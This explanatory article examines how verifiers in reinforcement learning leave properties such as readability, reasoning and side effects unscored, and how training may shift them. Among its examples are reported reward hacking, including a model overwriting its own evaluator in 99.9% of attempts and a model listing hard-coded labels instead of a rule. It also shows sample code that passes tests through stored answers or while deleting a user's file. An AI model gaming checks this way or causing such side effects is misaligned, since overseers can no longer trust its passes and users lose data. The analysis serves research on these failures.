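# Incomplete verifier coverage and drift in properties the verifier never checks

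## What does a verifier check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Developers increasingly train language models on tasks where a second program, called a verifier, can check the result. The verifier may be a test suite that runs the model's code, an answer matcher that compares its final number with an answer key, or a proof checker that goes through its formal proof step by step.

A verifier's coverage consists of the inputs and output properties that its verdict depends on. Anything else about the output can change without changing the verdict. For example, code can pass its tests and be very hard to read, and an invalid argument can end in the correct number. Readability and valid reasoning are then unscored properties, meaning that people care about them but the verdict doesn't depend on them. Two claims about unscored properties are often made together, although they need different evidence.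 The first is that many passing outputs lack these properties, and the second is that training on the verifier makes such outputs more common.

### From a verdict to a changed model

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, divides the later stages of a model's training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning rewards answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that learned model with a program, the verifier. The model being trained attempts a problem several times, the verifier scores each attempt (usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies,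 trace the name to a published training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Scoring takes little computation and needs no human annotator.

Developers typically keep a frozen copy of the model from before RLVR, called the reference model. During training, a KL penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the goal as maximizing the average of R − β·KL, where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They used a β of 0.001 in their runs.

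GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for this. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, eight in the runs of Cai and colleagues, and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in an answer, including comments and reasoning, gets that answer's advantage. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs that pass (false positives).

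Expert iteration is simpler. The developer samples many outputs, discards those that fail the verifier, fine-tunes the model to imitate the rest, and repeats the round with the new model. The failures aren't used in training, so they don't push the model away from similar outputs. The model is trained to imitate the whole of each passing output, including its style and any shortcuts or side effects.

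### What a pass fixes

Only a few fields have many programs that can grade an output. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) separates what a program can certify (that code compiles, or that an answer matches a reference) from statistics of the text, such as length or readability counts. It found some executable check in every field it examined, but outside code and mathematics the checks applied to few items. For example, most public comments cite no legal authority that a program could look up, and most press releases state no figure that a company filing could confirm. This is why RLVR concentrates on three kinds of verifier.

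| Verifier | What a pass fixes | What a pass leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | The final answer equals the reference under the matcher's rules | The reasoning, its clarity, any statement of doubt, whether the answer was a guess |
| Unit tests | The program returns the expected values on the tested inputs | Behaviour on other inputs, readability, speed short of a timeout, side effects the tests do not look for |
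| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement expresses the intended problem, and whether a person can follow the proof |

The answer matcher checks the least. Cai and colleagues prompted the model to reason step by step and put its result in a marked box, and the matcher tests only whether the last box in the response equals the key. It doesn't check the reasoning before the box, which could be excellent, irrelevant or missing. The proof checker is much stricter because it checks every step, but Gupta and Joshi point out that the core of Lean, a widely used proof language, certifies only the formal statement it is given. Someone still has to translate the problem into that statement correctly.

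### Four programs that pass

A function that converts a time such as "2:05" into minutes might have three tests: "0:30" should give 30, "1:00" should give 60, and "2:05" should give 125. Here are four versions of the function in Python.

```python
# Clean
def minutes(t):
    hours, mins = t.split(":")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)

# Stored answers
def minutes(t):
    return {"0:30": 30, "1:00": 60, "2:05": 125}[t]

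# Unreadable
def minutes(t):
    return (lambda q: sum(int(v) * 60**(len(q)-1-i)
            for i, v in enumerate(q)))(t.split(":"))

# Deletes a file
import pathlib
def minutes(t):
    pathlib.Path("notes.txt").unlink(missing_ok=True)
    hours, mins = t.split(":")
    return int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)
```

All four versions pass all three tests. The stored-answer version crashes on "3:10" and every other time outside its list. The unreadable version gives correct results for any hours and minutes but is hard to maintain. The last version computes the right number but also destroys the user's notes. If a GRPO group of eight contained these four versions and four failures, each of the four would receive an advantage of +1, so the reward would not favor the clean version over the other three.

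### Unsound and noisy verifiers

Incomplete coverage is easy to confuse with two other faults.

A verifier is sound if everything it accepts has the property it is meant to check. An unsound verifier makes mistakes about that property. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four mathematics answer checkers and found that one compared numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It therefore accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The other three checkers rejected them all. A test harness that the model can tamper with is the equivalent in code. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which a small model could overwrite its own evaluator. By the end, the model exploited this in 99.9% of attempts, while its real success rate was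 1.2%.

The stored-answer program is a false positive because it is wrong and the tests accept it. Each test gave a correct verdict on its own input, but there were too few inputs. A false positive can therefore come from an unsound check or from thin coverage, and which one to blame depends on what a pass is supposed to mean. Gupta and Joshi make the same observation about mathematics: when a matcher accepts a correct answer reached through flawed steps, that is a false positive only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning, not just correct answers.

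Noise here means random errors in the verdict and errors caused by formatting. Cai and colleagues checked two verifiers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the 500 problems of MATH500, a standard test set. The rule-based matcher rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In one rejected response, the model boxed 0.028672. The key had the same number as 448/15625, and the matcher required a fraction. A language model acting as judge made more errors of both kinds, with 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. One response it wrongly accepted had miscopied the question and then filled the rest of the response with empty answer boxes.

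The 52 rejections are 10.4% of all 500 items, but the rate among correct answers is higher. The judge wrongly accepted 168 responses, so at most 332 were correct, and the matcher rejected at least 15.7% of those. The matcher's record of no false acceptances is still impressive, but it gives no information about the reasoning. The treasure response included a Python snippet and what it presented as the snippet's output, and the matcher checked neither.

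Much of this noise has trivial causes. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical value, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures, and even a full stop after a correct expression could cause a failure.

The effect of verifier noise on training depends on its pattern. In the simplest model, the verifier passes a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and fails a correct one with probability ρ₁, regardless of what the answer looks like. The average reward is then ρ₀ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ₁ for a correct one, so the difference that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. With ρ₀ at 0.1 and ρ₁ at 0.2, it is 0.7. When Cai and colleagues injected noise at those rates, final average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.4%, compared with 31.8% with clean rewards.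 Other experiments have found much smaller losses. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty applies. Both conditions held in the runs by Cai and colleagues.

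When a verifier's errors depend on a feature of the response, a model can learn that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment where a faulty verifier rewarded responses containing the word "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Wrongful rejections can also teach habits. One model began answering in Chinese when its verifier rejected English. Formatting noise can therefore change a property that nobody meant to score.

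A verifier's coverage is incomplete when its verdict ignores something people want. Logicians call a formal system incomplete when it can neither prove nor refute some statement in its own language, and a proof procedure incomplete when it fails to prove something that follows. The closest parallel here is the matcher rejecting 0.028672, a true answer it could not recognise. That rejection is noise, and coverage would still be incomplete if the matcher recognised every true answer. Xin uses "coverage" differently, for the share of inputs on which a checker returns any verdict instead of crashing or timing out.

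### Untested inputs and unmeasured properties

The coverage gap is the share of passing outputs that lack a property people want but the verifier doesn't score. In the four programs, it has two sources. The first is too few tests. The stored-answer version passes because nobody tested "3:10". One more test of the same kind would catch it, and a large enough batch of random times would catch nearly any program like it. The second is that the tests compare only return values, so the unreadable version and the file-deleting version would pass any number of them. Catching the deletion requires a different kind of check, such as a sandbox that compares the disk before and after, and catching the unreadable code requires a person or a measure of readability that people trust.

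Verifiers differ in how much of their gap comes from untested inputs and how much from unmeasured properties. A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer has only one input, so an answer matcher's gap consists almost wholly of unmeasured properties. A proof checker can verify a theorem for all whole numbers, but it doesn't check whether the theorem matches the original problem or whether anybody can read the proof. Unit tests leave both kinds of gap. Adding more tests is a sensible way to cover more inputs, but it does nothing for the code's readability.

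### A gap at one moment, and drift over training

Suppose that 30 of every 100 passing programs from a trained model are unreadable. This coverage gap of 30% may be a good reason to review the code before using it, but it isn't evidence of drift, which is change in either direction over the course of training. Measuring drift also requires the figure from before training. If that was 30%, nothing changed. If it was 10%, readability got worse, and if it was 50%, training improved readability but still left a large gap. The comparison should use the same problems before and after training, because a trained model may pass harder problems than it used to, and those may call for denser programs.

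Gaps occur both with and without drift in the studies that Gupta and Joshi review. Zhang trained a model on tests that accepted some wrong programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward, but the amount of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate problems stayed about the same. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that called for a general rule, but their checker tested only the labels the rule should produce. One trained model listed the labels case by case instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of hard tasks. That figure describes a gap, while the evidence for drift is that the checker's score and the true score began to diverge at around step 250.

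Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematics and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that played no part in the reward. The model scored 73.9% before training, 73.9% after training on clean rewards and 43.9% after training on noisy ones. The score fell only in the noisy run, which suggests that the noise, rather than the training itself, caused the drop. However, the paper reports single figures without error margins.

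Noise can also produce apparent drift where there may be none. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) regraded a model's saved answers from before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. Under a strict parser that looked for the answer after a particular marker, the trained model solved 49 problems it had not solved before training and lost 5 it had. Under a more lenient parser, the same answers showed 5 problems gained and 10 lost, a difference well within chance.

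## Why would training change a property that earns no reward?

Training on unit tests can make readable programs rarer even though the tests ignore readability. Training that produces more passes will also produce fewer readable programs if those programs pass less often than unreadable ones, and more if they pass more often. This selection effect follows from the training objective, and a short formula gives its size. The formula leaves out other effects of real training, some of which can be larger.

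### The ideal case

Let V be the verdict, 1 or 0, and suppose that training finds the best possible policy for one prompt. A policy is a probability for every output the model could write. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the objective with a KL penalty of strength β is the sum over all outputs y of

π(y) · [V(y) − β·log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

The best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(V(y)/β) / Z

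where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the second line for V(y), which gives β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z, and put that into the first line. The objective becomes β·log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Only the divergence depends on π. It is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

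V takes only two values, so the formula multiplies the probability of every passing output by one number and the probability of every failing output by a smaller one. If a clean program and an unreadable one both pass, and the clean one was twice as likely before training, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

Now let q be a score for a property that the verifier ignores, for example 1 for a readable program and 0 for an unreadable one. If the pass rate is p, the average of q is p times its mean among passing outputs plus (1 − p) times its mean among failing outputs. In the ideal case, training raises p and leaves both means alone. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

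change in average q = (new pass rate − old pass rate) × (mean q among passing − mean q among failing)

The following numbers are illustrative. The pass rate rises from 40% to 95% in both rows.

| Case | Readable among passing | Readable among failing | Readable overall, before | Readable overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable programs pass less often | 60% | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Readable programs pass more often | 80% | 60% | 68% | 79% |

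In the first row, readability changes by 0.55 × (0.60 − 0.80), a fall of 11 percentage points. This could happen if short, clear solutions tended to miss awkward inputs and the solutions that handled them were dense. The second row swaps the shares, so readability rises by 11 points. The verifier is the same in both rows, so knowing that a property is unscored doesn't tell us which way it will move.

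The coverage gap, by contrast, stays the same in the first row, where 40% of passing programs are unreadable both before and after training. Someone who keeps only the programs that pass the tests would notice no change in quality. A coverage gap that grows on a fixed prompt is therefore evidence of something beyond simple selection.

Pooling several problems can hide this, even when the problems are the same before and after training. Suppose 90% of passing programs are readable on an easy problem and 40% on a hard one, both before and after training. Suppose also that the pass rate rises from 80% to 100% on the easy problem and from 10% to 90% on the hard one. With equal numbers of attempts at each, the coverage gap over all passing programs rises from 16% to 34%, because a larger share of them now solve the hard problem. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the gap for each problem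 separately and then averaging.

### When the penalty is weak or absent

In the ideal case, raising the pass rate from 40% to 95% takes a β of about 0.30. Cai and colleagues used 0.001. At that value, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^1000, so it would pass almost every time on any problem the reference model could solve at all. Their trained model fell far short of that. In real runs, how far the model moves usually depends more on the amount of training than on the penalty.

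Many developers leave out the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In training on human preferences, the penalty keeps the model close to outputs that the learned reward model can score accurately. A rule-based verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on staying close to those outputs, so they drop the penalty, which also saves memory and computation. This argument is fair for the property the verifier checks, but it doesn't cover readability or side effects, which the verifier doesn't check.

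Without the penalty, the objective no longer determines what happens to unscored properties. A policy that always writes correct code earns the maximum reward whether that code is clean or unreadable. Whether training moves toward clean or unreadable code depends on the starting model, the algorithm and chance, because training on finite samples can randomly shift a property over repeated rounds even when it has no effect on reward.

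### Properties that compete

The selection formula takes the difference between passing and failing outputs as given. One possible source is competition for a limited resource, which economists have examined when studying how to design pay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Another is paying factory workers by the piece, which can raise output but lower quality, or lead workers to abuse shared machines.

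In their model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The teacher enjoys some of the work, so t₂ isn't zero even though it earns nothing. The teacher chooses the level of t₂ at which a little more would add no cost. If pay for test scores then raises t₁ by a small amount, t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂ times that amount. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂, which is positive, is how quickly the marginal cost of t₂ rises with t₂.

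Test pay reduces the teaching of higher-order skills when the two tasks compete for the teacher's energy (C₁₂ is positive) and increases it when doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). C₁₂ also affects the best rate of test pay, which is a fraction whose numerator is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more of each kind of teaching.

Their extreme case is a home contractor who can focus on finishing on time, which the client can measure, or on courtesy and detail, which the client can't. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor ignores courtesy and detail. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the contractor focus entirely on finishing on time, so the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk.

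*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the design of AI rewards as closely related to this problem. The comparison is imperfect because a language model doesn't have a private cost of effort in the economists' sense, and a fixed wage would give GRPO no training signal. But in both cases it matters whether two properties compete. A response has a maximum length, so explanatory comments use tokens that could have gone into checking an edge case. A strict time limit can favour a fast algorithm over a clear one. In the time-conversion example, by contrast, the clean program left the user's notes alone without any tradeoff.

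In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more pessimistic result about competition. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the objective mentions only some of them. Increasing any attribute benefits the person and uses more of a shared, limited resource. The objective increases with every attribute it mentions, and the optimiser pushes it as high as possible. If this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could lower one of them a little and use the freed resource to improve the objective.

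The gains from that outcome could still outweigh the losses. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the losses are greater. It requires that, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually leaves the person below any given level of value, however low. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with two technical assumptions, are enough to meet it. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

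Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement quality raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally. The total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, if zero is their floor.

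RLVR meets these assumptions only in part. A pass/fail verdict has a maximum, so a program that already passes all its tests can't earn more by becoming less readable. The model can still earn more across a set of problems while it fails some of them, but developers stop training long before it reaches a complete optimum. Some unscored properties also use no scarce resource. The theorem is a good reason to worry about very long optimisation where properties compete, but it doesn't give a good basis for predicting what a few hundred training steps will do to code comments.

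Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the optimiser holds every unmentioned attribute constant, though they consider this hard to achieve in practice. A KL penalty is a rough substitute because it limits the total change in the model's outputs without singling out the properties people care about.

### Updates that spread between prompts

A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. The ideal case also leaves this out, because it solves for each prompt separately.

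Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out what this implies when each prompt has two kinds of answer. For each prompt, the gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the log-odds of the first kind of answer most quickly. For small steps, an update on prompt A changes the log-odds on prompt B by

learning rate × push from A × (gradient on A · gradient on B)

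The term in brackets is an inner product. It is positive when similar parameter changes make the first kind of answer more likely on both prompts, near zero when the prompts are unrelated, and negative when the changes conflict. For a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the expected push is (n − 1)·h·(1 − h) times the difference in average reward between the two kinds of answer, where n is the group size and h is the current probability of the first kind. With eight answers, an even split and a reward difference of 1, the push is 1.75. It drops to 0.33 once 95% of answers are of the first kind.

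Training on one prompt can change an unscored property on another. Suppose that heavy input checking helps programs pass a set of banking problems but doesn't affect whether a three-line script passes. Scripts with and without the checks earn the same average reward, so training on the script's own prompt favors neither. If the gradients for adding checks are similar on both kinds of prompt, training on the banking problems will also add checks to the script, and the script's reward won't counteract this. The share of passing scripts with needless checks can then rise, which can't happen in the ideal case. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover between verdicts on buggy and correct programs.

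Habits also carry over in much larger models. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter open model on five datasets built by their employer, Surge AI. They used each dataset to train a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, with no KL penalty. They trained one adapter to answer questions about PDF documents, then tested it on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks, unseen in training, that involve mail, chat and spreadsheets. It passed 21.5% of the tasks, compared with 13.5% for the base model, and looked in the spreadsheets and the inbox more often. It also broke at least one of a task's rules on 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the base model.

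An adapter trained on office tools broke rules less often than its base model (32.5% versus 37.3%). Its training reward dropped to zero or below whenever it changed something it was supposed to leave alone, while the document adapter's training had no such penalty. This contrast fits the idea that a scored property improved in one run and an unscored one drifted in the other. The drift could also have come from the document adapter giving up less often, since an attempt that gives up early has few chances to break a rule. A language model judged the answers in both training runs, so this is evidence about rewards in general rather than program verifiers in particular.

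Another adapter in the same study shows how incidental these changes can be. It learned to satisfy lists of requirements and, as a result, avoided formatting that a strict reader might object to. When asked to indent each line further than the last, it complied in 33.3% of attempts, down from 56.9% for the base model. It put the lines in a code block in 48 of 72 attempts, compared with 30 for the base model, and the unindented markers around the block broke the pattern.

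### Length as a by-product of the algorithm

The way an algorithm averages can also change an unscored property. GRPO's original objective divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. In the group of eight in which two answers pass, each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58, so each of its tokens gets a weight of −0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one. Among correct answers, it encourages the tokens of short ones more.

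Liu and colleagues argue that this bias explains part of the growth in response length that many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics questions with GRPO and with their own variant, Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test benchmarks, while accuracy held up. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. They also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the formal objective of PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't contain it.

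Other researchers mostly agree on the direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones, which suggests that the incorrect responses were a cause. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones during GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The effect can be small, at least early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while correct answers stayed at about 212. The measurement covers only 100 test problems, and the model may have failed different ones before and after training.

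*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance in each step. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that weights whole responses instead of individual tokens, where responses became shorter. Long wrong answers also occur without GRPO, since a model that has reached a dead end often keeps writing. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) cites a comparison in which longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in three models. The association was stronger in DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model, both trained with GRPO or a variant, than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper describes as trained without it. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that GRPO strengthened the association.

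There may be no neutral choice of average. A common alternative is to average over all the tokens in a group at once. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the balance between passing and failing answers then depends on which are longer. Averaging within each answer first avoids that problem but again gives less weight to tokens in long answers. So the choice of average can make answers drift longer or shorter, even though it has nothing to do with the verifier.

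### Unscored habits that help a model pass

Most of the examples so far have been unwelcome, but training should also improve many unscored properties. A model that checks its work will probably pass more often, so training on passes should encourage checking even though no test measures it. This corresponds to complementary tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and to the second row of the readability table.

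Mehta and Chen trained a coding adapter on real software repositories, each with a change requested by an expert. An attempt earned a reward only if the finished code passed every hidden test, and how the model got there did not affect the reward. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of similar tasks, the trained model wrote a test or scratch file of its own in 32.6% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the base model. It also ran the tests after its last change to the code more often, in 91.9% of attempts compared with 83.9%.

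One of their examples shows why this can help. The task was to make a messaging application read a certain login setting. The base model looked the setting up under the wrong name, ran the existing tests, none of which covered the new behaviour, and reported success. The trained model made the same mistake at first. It then wrote a temporary test, saw it fail, found the name the software actually used, corrected the code and deleted the test.

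Selection alone can't explain a change this large on the benchmark. In the ideal case, no prompt's pass rate falls. A habit's frequency can differ by at most 100 percentage points between passing and failing outputs, so the share of attempts with that habit can't change by more than the pass rate does. The pass rate rose by 5.2 points, while the share of attempts with a test or scratch file rose by 18.3. At least 13 of those points need another explanation, and spillover is the obvious candidate. Mehta and Chen had removed the benchmark's repositories from the training data, so the habit must have carried over from other code. The base model already solved about 87% of the tasks, and much of the extra testing probably happened on tasks it would have passed anyway.

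On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the share rose only from 82.6% to 85.9%, though it had little room to rise. The count includes scratch files as well as real tests. The company that built the training data also ran the evaluation, and the study doesn't show that writing more tests caused the higher pass rate. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a general expectation that whatever a verifier ignores will decay.

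The same reasoning is less reassuring for properties that don't help with passing. Documentation written for a future maintainer doesn't help code pass a hidden test, whereas overwriting the evaluator, where a model can do it, is a very effective way to pass.

### How far does online training move a model?

Another argument for optimism is that the change may be small. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on outputs it has just sampled. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The online runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

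The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied it most closely in a toy problem, where a small network had to label an image of an even digit with any even digit, and an image of an odd digit with any odd one. Which even digit the network produced was, in effect, an unscored property. Fine-tuning forced the network towards arbitrary correct labels, while reinforcement learning allowed its outputs to stay close to the original ones. When they instead fine-tuned it on the set of correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The small change in outputs protected the network, and reinforcement learning was just one way to keep that change small.

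They also tested an algorithm that trains only on the model's correct samples. It behaved much like GRPO, so the benefit seems to come from sampling the model's own outputs rather than from penalising its mistakes.

If a developer samples from a model and throws away every failure, the remaining distribution is the closest one to the original, in KL divergence, that always passes. π\* approaches this same distribution as β goes to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, ends at the closest always-passing policy available to the model. Their proof assumes a finite set of outputs, a pass/fail reward, some regularity conditions and a convex family of policies. Convexity means that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which generally isn't true of a neural network with a fixed number of parameters.

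These results suggest that large, arbitrary changes of style are less likely than under fine-tuning on somebody else's examples. They are much less reassuring about unscored properties in general. The benchmarks in the experiments measured other skills, such as general knowledge and following instructions, and none measured whether the model wrote readable code or left files alone. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, compared with 96% in the toy problem. Mehta and Chen's coding adapter, trained on its own outputs, more than doubled its rate of writing tests and scratch files on one benchmark.

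Staying close to the original model doesn't prevent selection either. In the first row of the readability table, the always-passing policy closest to the original has a KL divergence of 0.92 from it and writes readable programs 60% of the time, down from 72%. An always-passing policy that kept readability at 72% would be slightly further from the original, with a divergence of at least 0.95.

A small divergence can also allow a large relative change in how often something rare happens. Raising the pass rate from 40% to 95% takes a divergence of at least 0.70, but raising the share of programs that delete a user's file from 0.1% to 2%, a twentyfold increase, can take as little as 0.04.

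## How are coverage gaps measured, and how many passing programs are wrong?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs. Of these, 600 pass the tests, and 510 of the 600 are correct on every valid input. The gap is the pass rate minus the rate at which programs pass and also have the property people want:

gap = P(pass) − P(pass and property holds) = 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09

So 9% of all the programs earn a reward without being correct. Dividing by the pass rate gives the coverage gap as a share of passing programs, which is 0.09 / 0.60, or 15%. The 15% is useful to someone about to use a passing program, and the 9% to a developer who wants to know how much reward goes to wrong programs. One figure can change without the other. If training raised the pass rate to 80% and 15% of passing programs were still wrong, 12% of all programs would be wrong but pass, up from 9%.

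### Isolating drift

Researchers can measure drift by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and sampling from each one on the same prompts. Looking only at passing outputs and averaging the gap prompt by prompt, as in the previous section, removes most of the distortion from a changing mix of problems. Some distortion remains because a prompt the model couldn't solve at first has no passing outputs, so it enters the average only at later checkpoints.

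In this made-up example, the model makes eight attempts at each problem at each checkpoint.

| Problem | Passing, before | Wrong among them | Passing, after | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Hard | 0 | none to count | 5 | 4 |

The average gap per problem rises from 37.5% to 52%. On the easy and medium problems, which the model solved at both checkpoints, the average stays at 37.5%. The rise comes entirely from the hard problem, which has no earlier figure for comparison, so it isn't evidence of drift. The four wrong programs on the hard problem are still a good reason to distrust the trained model there.

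Eight attempts are also very few. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that if none of four passing samples is wrong, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 60%. Detecting rare side effects takes far more samples. If a model deletes a user's file in 0.1% of attempts, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

A coverage gap can also shrink without the model writing fewer wrong programs. In a small Llama model that Zhang trained for 800 steps, the share of passing programs that were definitely wrong fell by 0.25 percentage points per 100 steps. Most of the fall came early, when the pass rate was rising quickly, and the additional correct programs were enough to explain it. It therefore makes sense to report the gap as a share of both passing outputs and all outputs.

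### Line coverage and planted bugs

All these calculations require a way to check whether a passing program really has the property. For correctness, developers often start by examining the tests.

Line coverage is the simplest measure. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) define it in *RM -RF* as the number of lines the tests execute divided by the number of executable lines. The single test "0:30" runs every line of the clean time-conversion function, so coverage is 100%. It is also 100% for the version with stored answers and the version that deletes a file. Line coverage helps find code that no test has run, such as a branch for negative times, but it can't detect missing code or show whether the tests check the right results.

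*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test that checks only the returned list can run every line and still pass even if the function reorders the original.

Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, each producing a faulty version called a mutant, and runs the tests on every mutant. The score is the percentage of mutants that fail at least one test. The last line of the clean function is `int(hours) * 60 + int(mins)`, and four mutants of it give these results:

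| Change | "0:30" (should be 30) | "1:00" (should be 60) | "2:05" (should be 125) | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 becomes 61 | 30 | 61 | 127 | Yes |
| + becomes − | −30 | 60 | 115 | Yes |
| * becomes + | 90 | 61 | 67 | Yes |
| + becomes \| | 30 | 60 | 125 | No |

The tests catch three of the four mutants, for a score of 75%. The fourth uses Python's bitwise "or", which combines the binary digits of two numbers and happens to match addition on all three tests. It returns 61 for "1:05" instead of 65, so adding "1:05" as a test would raise the score to 100%. The new test would also catch the stored-answer program, which has no entry for "1:05".

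Bruches and colleagues cite a study at Meta in which engineers accepted over 70% of the tests that a mutation-guided system wrote. Many of the accepted tests didn't increase line coverage but substantially improved mutation scores.

Mutation testing has limits. Some mutants don't change what the program does, so no test can catch them, and they lower the score unless someone removes them. Mutants are also small edits to one program, while a model may make a different kind of mistake, such as misunderstanding the task. Even a perfect score doesn't mean the tests check readability or side effects.

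### Reference programs and hidden tests

Differential testing examines the program more directly by running it and a trusted reference program on many generated inputs and comparing the results. Here the clean function can serve as the reference, and the possible inputs are the 1,440 times from "0:00" to "23:59". The stored-answer program is right on only three of them, so almost any random input exposes it. The surviving mutant is wrong on 984, or 68%, so the chance that five random inputs all miss the error is only about 0.3%.

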